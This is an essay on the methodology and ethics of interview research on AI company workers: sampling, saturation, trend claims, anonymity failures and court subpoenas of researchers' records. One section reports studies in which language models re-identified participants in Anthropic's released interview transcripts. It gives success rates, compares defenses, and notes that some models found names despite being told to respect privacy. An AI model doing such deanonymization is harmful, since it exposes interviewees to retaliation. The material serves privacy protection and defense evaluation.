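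Field and colleagues didn't invite people at random either. They recruited largely through papers and workshops on related subjects, and asked participants to suggest others who might disagree with them. These suggestions probably widened the range of opinions, but they can't show how common each opinion is. Field and colleagues accept this and make no definitive claim about a consensus among AI researchers.

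The study is even less able to describe a particular company. Eleven participants worked or had worked at frontier AI developers, and the organizations represented included Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. An even split across those four would be fewer than three people each, and the list of participants doesn't show who worked where. The companies may also differ in ways that matter. Three participants thought the decision to release a model able to do AI research would vary by company, for instance because Meta had been more open with its models than OpenAI.

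Interviews with three people can be enough to support some claims about a whole company. For example, a release manager can accurately describe a rule that applies to everyone, such as who has to approve a new model. A researcher needs records or a much larger sample to find out how many teams follow the rule or what staff think of it.

### Generalizing from cases

Small advises Jane to stop thinking of her interviewees as a sample of 35 and to treat them as 35 cases. He takes the distinction between sampling logic and case logic from Robert Yin, who writes about case study methods. A survey researcher fixes the number of people in advance and asks them all the same questions. With case logic, the researcher uses each interview to decide whom to look for next and what to ask, and she learns how many interviews she needs only as she goes.

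Suppose a fairness specialist says that a product manager ignored her advice because a launch was near. The interviewer could look for a specialist on another team with a tight deadline and see whether the same thing happened. Yin calls this literal replication. The interviewer could also try theoretical replication, which means looking for a team without a deadline, where managers should listen more if the specialist's explanation is right. If managers ignore the advice there too, deadlines can't be the whole explanation.

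Small compares this to a psychologist who repeats an experiment with different groups until the results stop surprising him. The psychologist couldn't say what percentage of people show the effect, but he would have good reason to believe it exists.

Yin calls this kind of inference analytic generalization. The researcher uses a case to develop or test a theory, then uses the theory to predict what will happen elsewhere. For example, one might theorize from Ali and colleagues' interviews that companies ignore ethical advice when the people who receive it control the schedule and are rewarded for launching on time. Other researchers can't learn from this how many companies are like that, but they know what to look for.

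Spending a year in a typical AI company doesn't show what AI companies in general are like. Small imagines a woman who was an average American when he wrote: she was 36, had a high school education and had earned $36,911 the year before. Nobody would expect to learn the average American's opinion on Turkey joining the European Union by interviewing her for 200 hours. An unusual company may be more useful to study. If a company gave its ethics team the power to stop a launch, for example, a researcher could see what that power changes.

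Small also draws on the anthropologist Clyde Mitchell to separate good hypotheses from bad ones. An ethnographer who sees engineers skip a fairness form has no reason to conclude that engineers everywhere skip it. But she might notice that they skip it when a client is waiting and fill it in when a manager will read it. That conditional claim, based on a process she has observed, is worth testing elsewhere.

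In the sociologist Michael Burawoy's extended case method, a researcher explains what happens in one place by the larger economic and political forces acting on it. For example, she might trace a launch date from a team meeting to the executives who set it, and from them to investors and competitors. Burawoy is especially interested in cases that an existing theory can't explain, since they show where it needs to change. Small considers this a good way to improve theories but only a partial answer to his question, because it doesn't show when another organization would behave the same way.

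In *Naturalistic Inquiry* (1985), Yvonna Lincoln and Egon Guba leave readers to judge whether findings from one setting apply to another, which they call transferability. The researcher's job is to describe the setting in enough detail for people who know another setting to decide. For example, the founder of a 20-person startup might decide that findings from a company with a separate ethics department mostly don't apply to hers. Readers can do this only if a paper reports details such as the company's size, products and reporting lines, which researchers often leave out to protect participants.

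These approaches differ less from statistics than they may seem to. *What Can You Do With a Single Case?* calls the usual distinction between theoretical and empirical generalization untenable, because ethnographers who say they are developing a theory also imply that it holds in other places. For example, Vaughan described the normalization of deviance at NASA, and few people outside the space program would care about it if it had happened only there. A researcher who proposes such a theory should therefore say which other organizations she expects it to fit.

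What a small sample can show about a whole company depends on what the researcher thinks she has studied. *Which Cases Do I Need?* points out that qualitative researchers construct their cases by deciding which social category they are investigating. Interviews with fairness specialists could be about AI ethics, or about any employees who give advice they can't enforce. If they are about employees of that kind, privacy lawyers and hospital safety officers may be better comparisons than AI researchers at another company.

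### When more interviews stop adding anything

Without a fixed number of interviews, a researcher needs another reason to stop. The usual one is saturation, which FHI 360's *Riddle me this* defines as the point when new data produce little or no new information. The idea comes from grounded theory, a method in which researchers develop a theory while still collecting data. Hennink and Kaiser (2023) write in *Using Saturation to Estimate Qualitative Sample Sizes* that it originally concerned whether the data were adequate, not sample size as such. They list unclear definitions and "rubber stamping" among the problems with its wider use. Researchers can claim saturation without showing how they checked for it.

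Several teams have tested how many interviews it takes to reach saturation. In 2006 Greg Guest, Arwen Bunce and Laura Johnson worked through 60 interviews with women in Ghana and Nigeria, six transcripts at a time, and noted when new labels appeared. After six transcripts they had the basic elements of the main themes, and after 12 they had 92% of the labels they eventually used for the 30 Ghanaian interviews.

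Hennink and Kaiser (2022), in *Sample sizes for saturation in qualitative research*, found 23 tests of how large a sample must be to reach saturation, 17 using real data and six using statistical models. The studies with real data generally reached saturation after 9 to 17 interviews, or 4 to 8 focus groups, especially when the participants were fairly similar and the research question was narrow. Many studies of AI workers have more than 17 participants but don't meet those conditions. Rakova and colleagues' 26 interviewees, for instance, came from 19 organizations and had jobs ranging from law to sales.

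Recognizing a theme also takes fewer interviews than understanding it. In *Code Saturation Versus Meaning Saturation*, Hennink, Kaiser and Marconi analyzed 25 interviews. They had identified the range of themes after nine but needed 16 to 24 to understand them in depth. An interviewer at an AI company may hear about launch pressure in the first week but need many more conversations to learn who sets the launch date, who can move it and which objections would persuade them to.

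Saturation also applies only to the kind of people the researcher has interviewed. Twenty fairness specialists may stop saying anything new about product managers' power, yet Smith and colleagues heard quite a different account from product managers themselves. An interviewer who stays within one profession or circle of friends can reach saturation quickly and miss a great deal.

Braun and Clarke, in *To saturate or not to saturate?*, reject data saturation as a rule for deciding how many interviews a thematic analysis needs. They argue that researchers create themes by interpreting what people said, rather than finding them in the transcripts, and could create others by reading the same transcripts again. If the last five interviews produce no new themes, the interviewer may have run out of ideas while participants still had more to say.

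This objection is convincing for interpretations such as Metcalf and colleagues' three corporate logics, which another team might well have divided differently. It matters less for factual lists, such as the kinds of review a product goes through before launch. A paper could report how many new items each of the last ten interviews added, so that readers could judge whether the list was nearly complete.

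### Has awareness of responsible AI risen?

Claims about change are even harder to support, because they require comparing two samples. Deng and colleagues conclude that practitioners have become more aware of responsible AI (RAI). Studies published between 2019 and 2022 often found that developers didn't consider fairness or explainability relevant to their work, and some saw no such problems in it. In later studies, even people without RAI duties could usually explain why it matters. But most of these studies interviewed different people at different companies and asked them different questions.

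Oldfield's *Technical challenges and perception* (2023) provides one of the few numerical comparisons. Oldfield put Holstein and colleagues' survey questions to a new group of practitioners, and 45% said they prioritized fairness, compared with 21% in the original survey. Deng and colleagues report that Oldfield took this as a sign of a general move towards prioritizing fairness, but Oldfield wrote only that it "could indicate" one.

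Oldfield advertised the survey to more than 2,000 people, approached over 100 directly and received 21 responses, so the 45% represents about nine people. Even if the 21 had been a random sample, the margin of error would have been around 20 points. Chance alone would be unlikely to produce a rise from 21% to 45% if both samples had been random, but neither was.

Half of Oldfield's respondents worked at firms with fewer than 250 employees, whereas Holstein and colleagues had reached many people at very large companies. Healthcare and financial services were the most common fields in the new survey, and one respondent said that credit scoring is fundamentally about fairness. If 20% of teams at large software companies and 45% of teams at small lenders had prioritized fairness all along, surveying the first group and then the second would show a steep rise in that share, although nothing had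 changed.

Some practitioners also refused the survey because they feared their employer would dislike their answers, but then took part in a more general one about perceptions of AI. If they worked at companies that neglected fairness, their refusal made the 45% too high.

Oldfield's other results are mixed. About 40% of respondents said they had only just begun to prioritize fairness, which suggests real change. But the share who said they considered fairness when collecting data was smaller than in the original survey. The question about priorities also doesn't measure awareness, which Deng and colleagues define as recognizing that RAI issues exist and matter. They use "attitudes" for how much people value RAI compared with speed or accuracy.

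Researchers can avoid comparing different groups by interviewing the same people again. For *Experiencing and Addressing the Moral Ambivalence of Developing Digital Technology*, Vaast (2025) conducted 55 interviews with AI developers in 2020 and 43 in 2023. Deng and colleagues report that the same 26 people took part in both years, and that they saw a broad shift towards treating AI ethics as an important issue. The interview counts are consistent with this figure if other people took part in only one round or if some people gave several interviews.

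A change in what those 26 people said can't come from having recruited a different group, but it could have other causes. They were three years further into their careers, and the first interview may have made them think more about ethics. Anyone who dropped out may have been less interested in the subject. The 26 can't represent developers who entered the industry after 2020. Vaast set out to study how developers handle decisions with good moral arguments on both sides, which isn't the same as measuring awareness.

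Geography could also explain part of the trend. Deng and colleagues found consistently higher awareness in studies of European practitioners, who often mentioned European Union regulations, while several studies found that technically trained people in Asia played down RAI. If more of the later studies recruited Europeans, average awareness would appear to rise even if no individual had changed. Comparing early and late studies from the same country would show how much difference this makes.

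Awareness has probably risen all the same. Surveys, interviews and practitioners' recollections all suggest that it has, and new laws and company policies are an obvious cause. The size of the increase is unknown. To measure it, researchers would need to ask random samples of staff at the same companies the same questions every few years, and interview some of those people again.

### Claims that a small sample can support

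One well-studied case can establish that something exists. If a researcher sees a single team abandon a safety test to meet a deadline, or finds records of it, then deadlines can lead teams to abandon safety tests. Small includes the discovery of a new process or practice among the claims that a single case can justify.

A small study can also show how a practice comes about. Passi and Barocas used a single project to explain how a lack of data led a company to judge customers by a credit score cutoff. A survey of 1,000 companies might show how many use such a cutoff but not why they chose it. Other companies may use the same cutoff for different reasons, so the explanation still needs testing there.

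A small sample can disprove a universal claim. Two of Field and colleagues' 25 participants clearly rejected the idea that AI systems could recursively improve themselves, so not every AI researcher took the idea seriously in 2025. Ali and colleagues' interviews also contradict the claim that ethics staff never get a product changed, if the people who described such changes were right. One specialist could disprove the opposite claim, that companies always act on ethical advice, by producing a written recommendation and showing that the company launched the product without following it.

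## How interviewees can be recognised despite anonymity

If a specialist showed a researcher written advice that her company had ignored, the study would be much stronger, but her colleagues might recognise her at once. Researchers who interview AI workers therefore change names and leave out details. How well this protects interviewees depends on what the reader already knows.

### Recognition without a leak

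Deductive disclosure means recognizing an unnamed participant from the combination of details reported about them. The Online Ethics Center's *Author's Commentary on "Keeping Things Private"* takes the term from a 1992 guide by Joan Sieber and gives the example of a study of teachers that names their school district. Someone who knows the district could pick out a teacher by age, gender and years of service.

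Karen Kaiser wrote a 2009 article on this problem after encountering it in her interviews with women treated for breast cancer. One woman, "Rachel", said she avoided the cancer center's support group because she was a lesbian and didn't feel she fitted in, according to Relias Media's *Avoid 'deductive' disclosures by revamping informed consent*. Kaiser had agreed to present her findings to the center's doctors and nurses, who knew Rachel's orientation and may have had no other openly lesbian patients. Kaiser couldn't find a way to report the story without identifying her, so she left it out, and the staff didn't hear about a problem with the group that they might have been able to fix.

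Deductive disclosure differs from a data breach because the reader needs only the published text. In a breach, someone gets hold of the recordings, or of the list that links pseudonyms to names, through theft, carelessness or a court order. Researchers can reduce that risk by encrypting files and deleting them early, but neither precaution prevents deductive disclosure.

The sociologist Martin Tolich drew attention to readers who know the participants. *Internal Confidentiality* (Tolich, 2004) distinguishes external confidentiality, which protects participants from being identified by people outside the research, from internal confidentiality, which protects them from each other. For example, an engineer and her manager may both give interviews, read the paper and recognise what the other said. *Practicing Ethics and Ethics Praxis* (Tolich and Tumilty, 2020) uses "deductive disclosure" as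 another name for the loss of internal confidentiality. But strangers can also deduce who someone is, so it helps to use "deductive disclosure" for identification by deduction, whoever the reader is, and to reserve "internal confidentiality" for the promise to protect participants from each other.

Promises of anonymity have often failed. Carolyn Ellis studied a fishing community on Chesapeake Bay and chose pseudonyms that began with the same letters as the real names. When another researcher read the book aloud to residents who couldn't read, they recognized themselves and their neighbors and were furious. In a town that sociologists had called "Springdale", the Fourth of July parade ended with a manure spreader carrying an effigy of "The Author". In another town, someone had penciled everyone's real name beside the pseudonym in the library's copy of an anthropologist's book.

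AI researchers in the close-knit safety community may know each other nearly as well as people in a fishing village do. Tolich and Tumilty advise interviewers never to promise anonymity, because the interviewer always knows who said what. Interviewers can promise confidentiality, but should explain its limits.

### From 4,000 people to one

Suppose a paper describes a participant at an AI company with 4,000 employees, and a reader has worked out which company it is.

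| What the paper reveals about the participant | Employees who still fit |
|---|---|
| Works, or recently worked, at the company | 4,000 |
| Belonged to the safety group | 120 |
| Was on the team that tests new models | 9 |
| Was a research engineer | 3 |
| Left in March | 1 |

The first detail fits 3% of the 4,000 people, the second fits 7.5% of those, and the third and fourth each fit a third of the people remaining. That leaves one person (4,000 × 0.03 × 0.075 × ⅓ × ⅓ = 1). None of the details is unusual, since the company may have hundreds of research engineers and dozens of people may have left in March. Even twelve details that each fit half of the remaining people could narrow 4,096 people down to one.

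If a paper gives a participant a pseudonym, a reader can use it to connect details that appear on different pages, such as the participant's team, job and departure. The pronoun "she" may also rule out half the candidates.

A colleague of the interviewee starts much further down the table. Someone from the testing team has only nine people to consider, and one remark about an argument with a manager may be enough to identify the interviewee. Leaving out the departure date would leave a stranger with three candidates, but this colleague with perhaps only one.

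Readers may also identify the wrong person. Tolich and Tumilty imagine a survey in which one of three high-ranking women officers took part. If the report links gender to particular answers, people will speculate about all three, and two of them may get the blame for answers they never gave. At an AI company, a manager could come to distrust an employee who had declined to be interviewed.

### Why k-anonymity doesn't solve the problem

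In computer science, k-anonymity is a formal measure of how well people are hidden in a table of data. A table is k-anonymous if each person's combination of quasi-identifiers (attributes that someone could match with outside information) appears in at least k rows. Latanya Sweeney, who developed the measure, found that three seemingly harmless quasi-identifiers, ZIP code, birth date and gender, were enough to single out about 87% of Americans.

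Field and colleagues' list of participants gives each person's type of employer and broad role. Seven rows read "Frontier AI Company" and "Research Scientist", so in terms of k-anonymity, k is 7 for those people. But five of the 25 participants, including the only startup founder, have a description that nobody else in the list shares, so k is 1 for the whole table. A unique description hardly helps a stranger identify the founder, because the world has a great many startup founders. It is more useful to someone who knows who took part, as participants easily can when they recruit each other.

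Researchers can make interviewees harder to identify by describing them more vaguely, but this only covers the attributes the researchers thought of. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, point out that k-anonymity, which makes each person indistinguishable from at least k − 1 others, was designed for structured databases. In an interview, almost any detail can help identify the speaker. *Barriers to sharing qualitative interview data and suggestions to overcome them*, a literature review, warns that a colleague may recognize a manner of speaking or a single phrase that the researcher left in the transcript because it seemed insignificant.

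Grouping a participant with many others who share the same identifying details also fails to protect them when everyone in the group gave the same answer. All seven of Field and colleagues' participants at frontier developers said that their colleagues regularly discussed automated AI research. Anyone who knows that a certain person was one of the seven therefore knows that person's answer, without working out which record is theirs. This answer was harmless, but it would not have been if all seven had said that their managers ignored safety warnings.

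### What studies of AI workers do

Field and colleagues replaced names with pseudonyms and institutions with general descriptions, following a method that Saunders, Kitzinger and Kitzinger (2015) had developed for interviews with the families of people in vegetative and minimally conscious states. Field and colleagues also grouped the frontier developers together, defining a frontier AI company as xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic. A reader who knows only that someone is a research scientist at one of these companies could be reading about any of a very large number of people.

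The quotations are less well protected than the list because many carry a participant number, which lets a reader gather everything that one participant said and look for a pattern. The numbers are still useful because they show whether six striking quotations came from six people or from one. *Rethinking success, integrity, and culture in research (part 2)*, which draws on interviews in the small research system of Flanders, accepted that someone might recognise a quotation but took extra precautions so that this wouldn't expose the speaker's other remarks.

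Another solution is to label quotations with participant numbers but not link those numbers to personal details. *Expatriate Nurses' Experiences of Psychological Safety and Cultural Adaptation*, based on interviews with 17 nurses in Saudi Arabia, gives nationality, workplace and specialty only as totals for the sample. Readers can check that the quotations come from different nurses, but not whether nurses of one nationality described different experiences from the others.

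Letting participants review their quotations, as Field and colleagues did, is probably the best way to keep coworkers from recognising them, because participants know which phrases would give them away at work. But they review only their own quotations, so if two participants describe the same quarrel, a reader who recognises one may recognise the other too.

Ali and colleagues changed the names of people and companies and mostly described their participants as a group. About half were white, 60% were men, and their employers had from about 6,000 to several hundred thousand employees. But the researchers also reported the race, gender and career of some participants under pseudonyms, because readers couldn't otherwise judge the finding about marginalized workers.

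The four participants who refused to be recorded protected themselves mainly against a data breach, because there was no recording to leak. A colleague could still recognize them as easily as anyone else in the study if the researcher's notes contained the same details a recording would have captured and the paper used them.

### What the other remedies cost

To keep interviewees from being recognised, researchers usually remove details, make them vaguer or replace them with invented ones. The review of research on sharing interviews found 12 sources that suggested removing details, 16 that suggested using vaguer categories and 12 that suggested inventing details. Inventing details is the riskiest for the evidence, because readers can see that a detail is missing or vague, but not that it is false.

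Changing one detail to disguise a person can hide something important from readers. In his study of how a hospital trained its surgeons, Charles Bosk changed the gender of a resident to protect her. Murphy and Jerolmack's *Ethnographic masking in an era of data transparency* recounts that almost 30 years later he revealed she had been the only woman in the group. By then he thought gender had been central to how the hospital treated its residents, which he hadn't noticed at the time. He wrote that the change "makes the critique I did not make impossible for others to make."

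A composite character combines several real people so that no single person fits the description. It can also suggest events that never happened. Suppose a manager overruled one fairness specialist, and another resigned after a reorganization. If a researcher merges the two, readers will naturally think that the specialist resigned because of being overruled.

Delaying publication seems more honest, since the researcher changes nothing. After three years the participant may have a new employer who can't punish her for what she said about the old one, and the unreleased model she mentioned may be public. But the findings will describe a company that has since changed greatly. Delay may also make participants easier to recognise, because more information about people becomes public over time. Li (2026) makes this point in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* about scientists who describe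 unfinished work in an interview and later publish it.

Researchers can also ask for consent in stages. Kaiser proposes a second form after the interview, when participants know what they have said and can choose how the researcher may use it. She also wants researchers to list every likely audience beforehand, including any that knows the participants well. Tolich and Tumilty recommend process consent, in which the researcher repeatedly asks participants whether they want to stay in the study. They quote the psychologist Ruthellen Josselson, who says the idea "strikes terror into researchers", because a participant may withdraw when the analysis is nearly finished. In research on AI companies, withdrawals could also bias the results. People with the most damaging stories have the most to fear, so the remaining interviews may make a company look better than it is.

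Tolich and Tumilty discuss a researcher who faced almost the same problem as someone studying frontier AI developers. The researcher was comparing a few institutions in a small country, where any informed reader could identify the institutions and probably the individuals. Participants had checked their own transcripts but hadn't seen how their accounts would look next to conflicting ones. The researcher planned to put short case descriptions in the thesis and the details in confidential appendices for the examiners. Tolich and Tumilty think the researcher should have gone back and asked each participant whether they still wanted to take part. If participants in a study of AI workers agreed, a journal's reviewers could read a fuller version under a confidentiality agreement, which would give other readers some assurance that the evidence exists.

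### The case against masking

In *The Ethical Dilemmas and Social Scientific Trade-offs of Masking in Ethnography*, the sociologists Jerolmack and Murphy (2019) argue on both ethical and scientific grounds that masking shouldn't be the default. Masking means hiding or distorting information that identifies people, places and organizations.

The ethical objection to masking is that it implies a promise researchers often can't keep. Nancy Scheper-Hughes called an Irish village "Ballybran" and altered details about its people, but a reporter publicly named the village and the villagers worked out who was who. She later wrote that this practice "fools few and protects no one", except perhaps the anthropologist. Some participants also prefer to be named. When Jerolmack let people choose whether to be named in his book *The Global Pigeon*, only one asked for anonymity. Three university ethics boards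 have approved his use of real names, so the rules don't always require masking.

The scientific objection to masking is that it prevents other researchers from checking and extending a study. Jerolmack moved to Williamsport, Pennsylvania, to study how drilling for shale gas was changing the town. An ethnography of the area published just before the drilling began should have been an ideal baseline, but the earlier researcher had disguised the local leaders, organizations and events. By contrast, Eric Klinenberg's book on a deadly heat wave gave the victims pseudonyms but named Chicago and two of its neighborhoods, so other researchers could test his explanation against statistics for the rest of the city.

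Jerolmack would name people and places unless there is a good reason not to, while his co-author Murphy prefers to decide case by case with the participants. She points out that even a weak pseudonym keeps the study from appearing when an employer or a relative searches for a participant's name years later.

Pugh and Mosseri reply in *Trust-building vs. "just trust me"* (2023) that the critics wrongly assume readers must trust an ethnographer blindly unless someone can verify the facts. Pugh and Mosseri say that ethnographers earn trust through the detail in the text, the way they handle contradictions, and openness about their own role. They also expect new demands for disclosure to fall hardest on students, junior researchers and scholars from marginalized groups, who are least able to refuse. They add that Jerolmack and Murphy have softened their position since 2019. Murphy, Jerolmack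 and Smith still argue in *Ethnography, Data Transparency, and the Information Age* (2021) that ethnographers' habits are increasingly out of step with what research now requires.

Pugh and Mosseri's reply is convincing for interpretations, such as why engineers joke about a company's mission. It is less convincing for factual claims, such as that an unnamed company released a model that had failed a safety test, because readers can't tell from careful writing whether that happened.

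Victoria Reyes, who disagreed with the critics, distinguished three models of transparency in 2018: naming places, naming people, and sharing data. A researcher can adopt one without the others. For AI companies, naming the place would mean naming the employer. Readers could then compare the interviews with the company's published safety policy and its record of releases. Another team could also return in five years, which only Passi and Barocas can easily do at "DataVector". But naming the employer would also give every reader the information in the first row of the table above. It is reasonable when participants' descriptions stay vague or many people took part, and dangerous when the study covers one small team.

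Naming people suits executives who speak for their company and anyone whose account is already public, but rarely junior staff. People seldom risk their jobs by appearing in a book about pigeons, so *The Global Pigeon* provides little evidence of whether a safety tester would choose to be named. Sharing data, the last of Reyes's models, has become much riskier since she wrote.

### Language models and published transcripts

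On December 4, 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews about how people use AI at work. An AI system had interviewed 1,000 people from the general workforce, 125 scientists and 125 people in creative jobs. The company had removed some identifying details, but within a year four papers showed that language models with web search could still identify some participants.

Li examined the scientists' interviews first and found 24 that mentioned published work. A language model found the publication for six of them. Some of these publications were dissertations, which have a single author. A paper with several authors only narrows the search to that group. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents. Lermen and colleagues then tried to identify 33 of the scientists and judged that they had correctly identified nine. They rejected two further matches that contradicted the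 transcripts.

*LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) describes a search of all 1,250 transcripts, which found 53 that pointed to a specific person or a small group, such as a paper's co-authors. In October, *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) reported 43 verified matches in the same collection, or 3.4%. The papers share researchers but their counts differ, and outsiders can't tell which is closer because they have no list of the real participants. Most people in the collection were not identified, but participants can't know beforehand whether they will be.

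Li argues that identification could harm these interviewees, because some had admitted to doubts about their technical skills, some had criticized colleagues, and some had described uses of AI that their institution or a journal might not allow. The day after the release, Li wrote to Anthropic and suggested that it withdraw the data and ask participants for consent again. The company answered that participants had agreed to the publication of their raw transcripts and had been told not to share identifying details if they wanted to stay anonymous. It called its redactions "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". It then clarified this in its description of the data, but had taken no further action by January 8, 2026.

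Anthropic's answer is only partly satisfactory. Consent to publication matters, but the interviewer had told people in the general workforce group that nothing they shared would be "personally attributed" to them, so they could reasonably have expected more than a courtesy. Participants also had to judge which details could identify them, which much more experienced researchers have got wrong for decades.

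To test defenses properly, Wen and Li needed transcripts whose subjects they knew. They generated 822 artificial interviews based on real people who had described themselves publicly on Reddit. The five best of 15 model setups named the right person in 47% to 48% of them. These people had unusually visible lives online, so the figure doesn't apply to interviewees in general. Wen and Li then took 143 transcripts that at least one model had identified, and compared several defenses:

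- Standard software that masks names reduced the average success rate from 75% to 62%. At least one model still identified the person in 85% of the transcripts.
- Removing passages that an AI system had learned to recognize as revealing brought the average down to 35%.
- Replacing identifying facts with plausible false ones brought it down to 34%, and protected 44 of the 143 people from every model.
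- Instructing the models to respect privacy brought it down to 22%, but some models still found the name and merely left it out of their answer.

The last of these defenses depends on whoever is using the model, so it doesn't help against someone who means harm. Lermen and colleagues suggest that AI companies could watch for misuse and train models to refuse such requests, but they are pessimistic about it. Wen and Li add that models anyone can download, whose use nobody supervises, performed about as well as the best commercial ones. Including false facts protects interviewees better, but it has the same drawback as Bosk's decision to change a surgeon's gender.

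Li and colleagues' own defense is a system that rewrites only the revealing passages and is meant to keep what a researcher would need. Models still identified between 26 and 40 of the 53 vulnerable transcripts after standard masking, but at most seven after this rewriting. The rewritten versions kept 72% to 76% of the links between a person's background and what they said. This is a good result for privacy, but a social scientist studying whether junior and senior staff think differently could need the roughly one quarter of links that were lost.

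Some researchers don't publish transcripts. *Tracing anxious lives*, a study based on biographical interviews about anxiety, shares its transcripts only with individual researchers who sign an agreement on their use. This would suit studies of AI workers, since a second team could check the coding without the interviews being published online.

The short quotations in most studies of AI workers give a model far less information than a whole transcript, but none of the four papers tested how often such quotations are enough to identify the speaker. AI researchers may be easier to identify than most people, because they publish papers, give talks and argue online about the same subjects they discuss in interviews. An employer also has staff lists, leaving dates and internal messages that outsiders can't search.

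Lermen and colleagues recommend that researchers test whether a model can identify anyone in their data before releasing it. Researchers who study AI companies need to choose this model carefully. Field and colleagues used Claude on their anonymized transcripts, although Anthropic, which makes Claude, employed some of the people they were studying. A contract may forbid the company to look at such material, but participants might still object. Running a model on the researcher's own computer avoids this problem, and Li and colleagues found that downloadable models rewrote transcripts about as safely as a commercial one.

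## Whether courts can obtain confidential interviews

Even if readers can't identify a researcher's interviewees, she may still have their recordings and a list of their names, and a court can order her to hand these over. The process usually begins with a subpoena, a legal demand to testify or produce documents. In an American civil case, a lawyer for either side can issue one without asking a judge first, and can send it to someone who has no part in the dispute. The recipient can ask a judge to quash (cancel) it. If the judge declines, a recipient who still refuses to comply risks fines or jail for contempt of court.

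A privilege is a legal right to withhold information from a court, such as what a client tells a lawyer. Scholars have claimed a researcher's privilege for confidential research material, but Congress has never enacted a general one, so they usually ask judges to treat them like journalists. Journalists rely partly on the First Amendment's protection of speech and the press, and partly on shield laws, which protect them from having to reveal sources or notes.

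### Microsoft and the Netscape interviews

The closest precedent for a study of AI workers comes from the 1990s, when Michael Cusumano of MIT and David Yoffie of Harvard interviewed more than 40 current and former employees of Netscape, whose web browser competed with Microsoft's. The government was suing Microsoft for illegally using its dominance in operating systems to win the browser market. Microsoft argued that Netscape had lost its lead through its own mistakes, and it obtained the manuscript of the professors' book, which quoted Netscape staff about some of those mistakes. In September 1998, a month before the trial, Microsoft subpoenaed the professors' notes, tapes and transcripts. The professors refused to produce them, and a district judge in Massachusetts ruled in their favor.

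The First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, upheld that decision in *Cusumano v. Microsoft* (1998). Judge Selya reasoned that courts protect journalists because sources would stop talking to them if anyone could subpoena their notes, and that the same is true of scholars. The professors had interviewed people to publish what they learned, so the court gave them the same protection as reporters.

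Microsoft argued that the interviews weren't confidential, since the professors had already shown quotations to Netscape's managers and to outside reviewers. The court agreed that they weren't completely private. But nobody outside the research had seen the full tapes and transcripts, and the professors had personally promised each interviewee a chance to correct or object to quotations before publication. The court considered that enough to justify significant protection.

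Finally, the court weighed Microsoft's need against the harm of disclosure. Microsoft had a real use for the material, but the manuscript named the people it quoted, so its lawyers could have questioned them directly. Executives who feared disclosure might refuse to talk to any scholar. The professors also had no stake in the lawsuit, which counted in their favor. The court therefore refused to give Microsoft the whole collection. The appeals court approved of the district judge's offer to read particular items privately if a quotation in the book conflicted with other evidence.

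Microsoft wanted interviews with a competitor's staff. The questions would be somewhat different if an AI developer subpoenaed interviews with its own employees, as the last column of the table suggests.

| The professors' arrangement | Its effect in 1998 | Its likely effect if the interviewees' own employer wants the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| A non-disclosure agreement with Netscape, with an exception for court orders | Helped to show that the professors had bargained for access in confidence | Little help, because the agreement protects the employer's secrets and the employer can waive it |
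| A promise that interviewees could review their quotations | Counted as a form of confidentiality | Still useful, especially with a written promise to keep names from the employer |
| A Netscape official in the room | Weakened the claim, but not fatally | Probably very damaging, because the employer has already heard what its staff said |
| Interviewees' names in the manuscript | Reduced Microsoft's need for the tapes | Less need for the tapes, but no protection from the employer |

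The last row is a problem for researchers who use pseudonyms. Microsoft could question Netscape's staff because it knew their names. A litigant who doesn't know the names can argue that only the researcher can supply them, so pseudonyms may strengthen the case for a subpoena.

### The Boston College recordings

Fourteen years later, the same court reached the opposite result in a murder investigation. From 2001 to 2006, researchers for Boston College's Belfast Project recorded interviews with former members of the Irish Republican Army (IRA) and of loyalist paramilitary groups about the conflict in Northern Ireland. The interviewees signed forms that barred access to the tapes during their lifetimes unless they approved it. In 2011, British authorities were investigating the 1972 abduction and death of Jean McConville, whom the IRA had suspected of informing. They asked the United States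 for help under a treaty, and American officials subpoenaed the college.

Two of the project's researchers, Ed Moloney and Anthony McIntyre, tried to stop the handover. In a 2012 opinion by Chief Judge Lynch, the First Circuit rejected their First Amendment claim on the basis of *Branzburg v. Hayes*, a 1972 case in which the Supreme Court decided 5–4 that reporters must testify before grand juries like anyone else. (A grand jury is a group of citizens that decides whether there is enough evidence to charge someone with a crime.) The court reasoned that if reporters who had promised confidentiality couldn't refuse to give evidence in a criminal inquiry, academics couldn't either. It distinguished *Cusumano* as a dispute between private parties, in which the public interest in solving crimes wasn't at stake, and added that the researchers would have lost under *Cusumano*'s balancing test too.

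In the law journal note *Who's Quashing Who?* (2014), Rosing found this result unsurprising but thought the court had rejected a "scholar's privilege" with far too little analysis. At the time, Judge Torruella had reluctantly agreed that *Branzburg* decided the case, but he insisted that the First Amendment gives scholars some protection, which the needs of a criminal investigation outweighed in this case.

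In 2013, Torruella wrote the court's decision on the college's own appeal. The government argued that judges had no power to narrow a subpoena issued under the treaty. Torruella rejected this, because enforcing subpoenas is a job for courts and they needn't approve them automatically. The college wanted the court to release only interviews "directly relevant" to McConville's death, but the judges applied the ordinary, broader test of relevance. The lower court had ordered the college to hand over 85 interviews, but the appeals judges read the interviews themselves and reduced this to 11. One person had given 42 interviews, of which only two contained anything relevant.

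So even a scholar without a privilege can gain a lot by asking a judge to read the material. Prosecutors in Northern Ireland used some of the recordings against Ivor Bell, a former IRA leader accused of encouraging McConville's murder, but in 2019 the judge excluded them as unreliable and directed the jury to clear him.

Scholars elsewhere have also lost in criminal investigations. In 1993 the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, ruled against Rik Scarce, a doctoral student in sociology at Washington State University who had refused to tell a grand jury about conversations with animal rights activists. He spent 159 days in jail. Most frontier AI developers are based in California, and stealing trade secrets is a federal crime, so prosecutors investigating a leak from one of these companies could plausibly want a sociologist's interviews.

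### Where journalists stand in 2026

Scholars usually ask for the same protection as journalists, so the extent of journalists' protection matters. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Reporter's Privilege and Government Employee Confidential Sources* (2026), most federal appeals courts have recognized a qualified privilege under the First Amendment, which a strong enough need can overcome. Some apply it only in civil cases, and at least one court has read *Branzburg* as ruling out any privilege. None seems to let a reporter refuse a grand jury subpoena, except perhaps one issued in bad faith.

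Most states have shield laws, but Congress has never passed a federal one. A state's shield law applies in its own courts. It can also apply in federal court when parties from different states have a dispute under state law, but it generally doesn't apply in cases under federal law, such as antitrust or copyright cases. A scholar can't know at the time of an interview which kind of case might come later.

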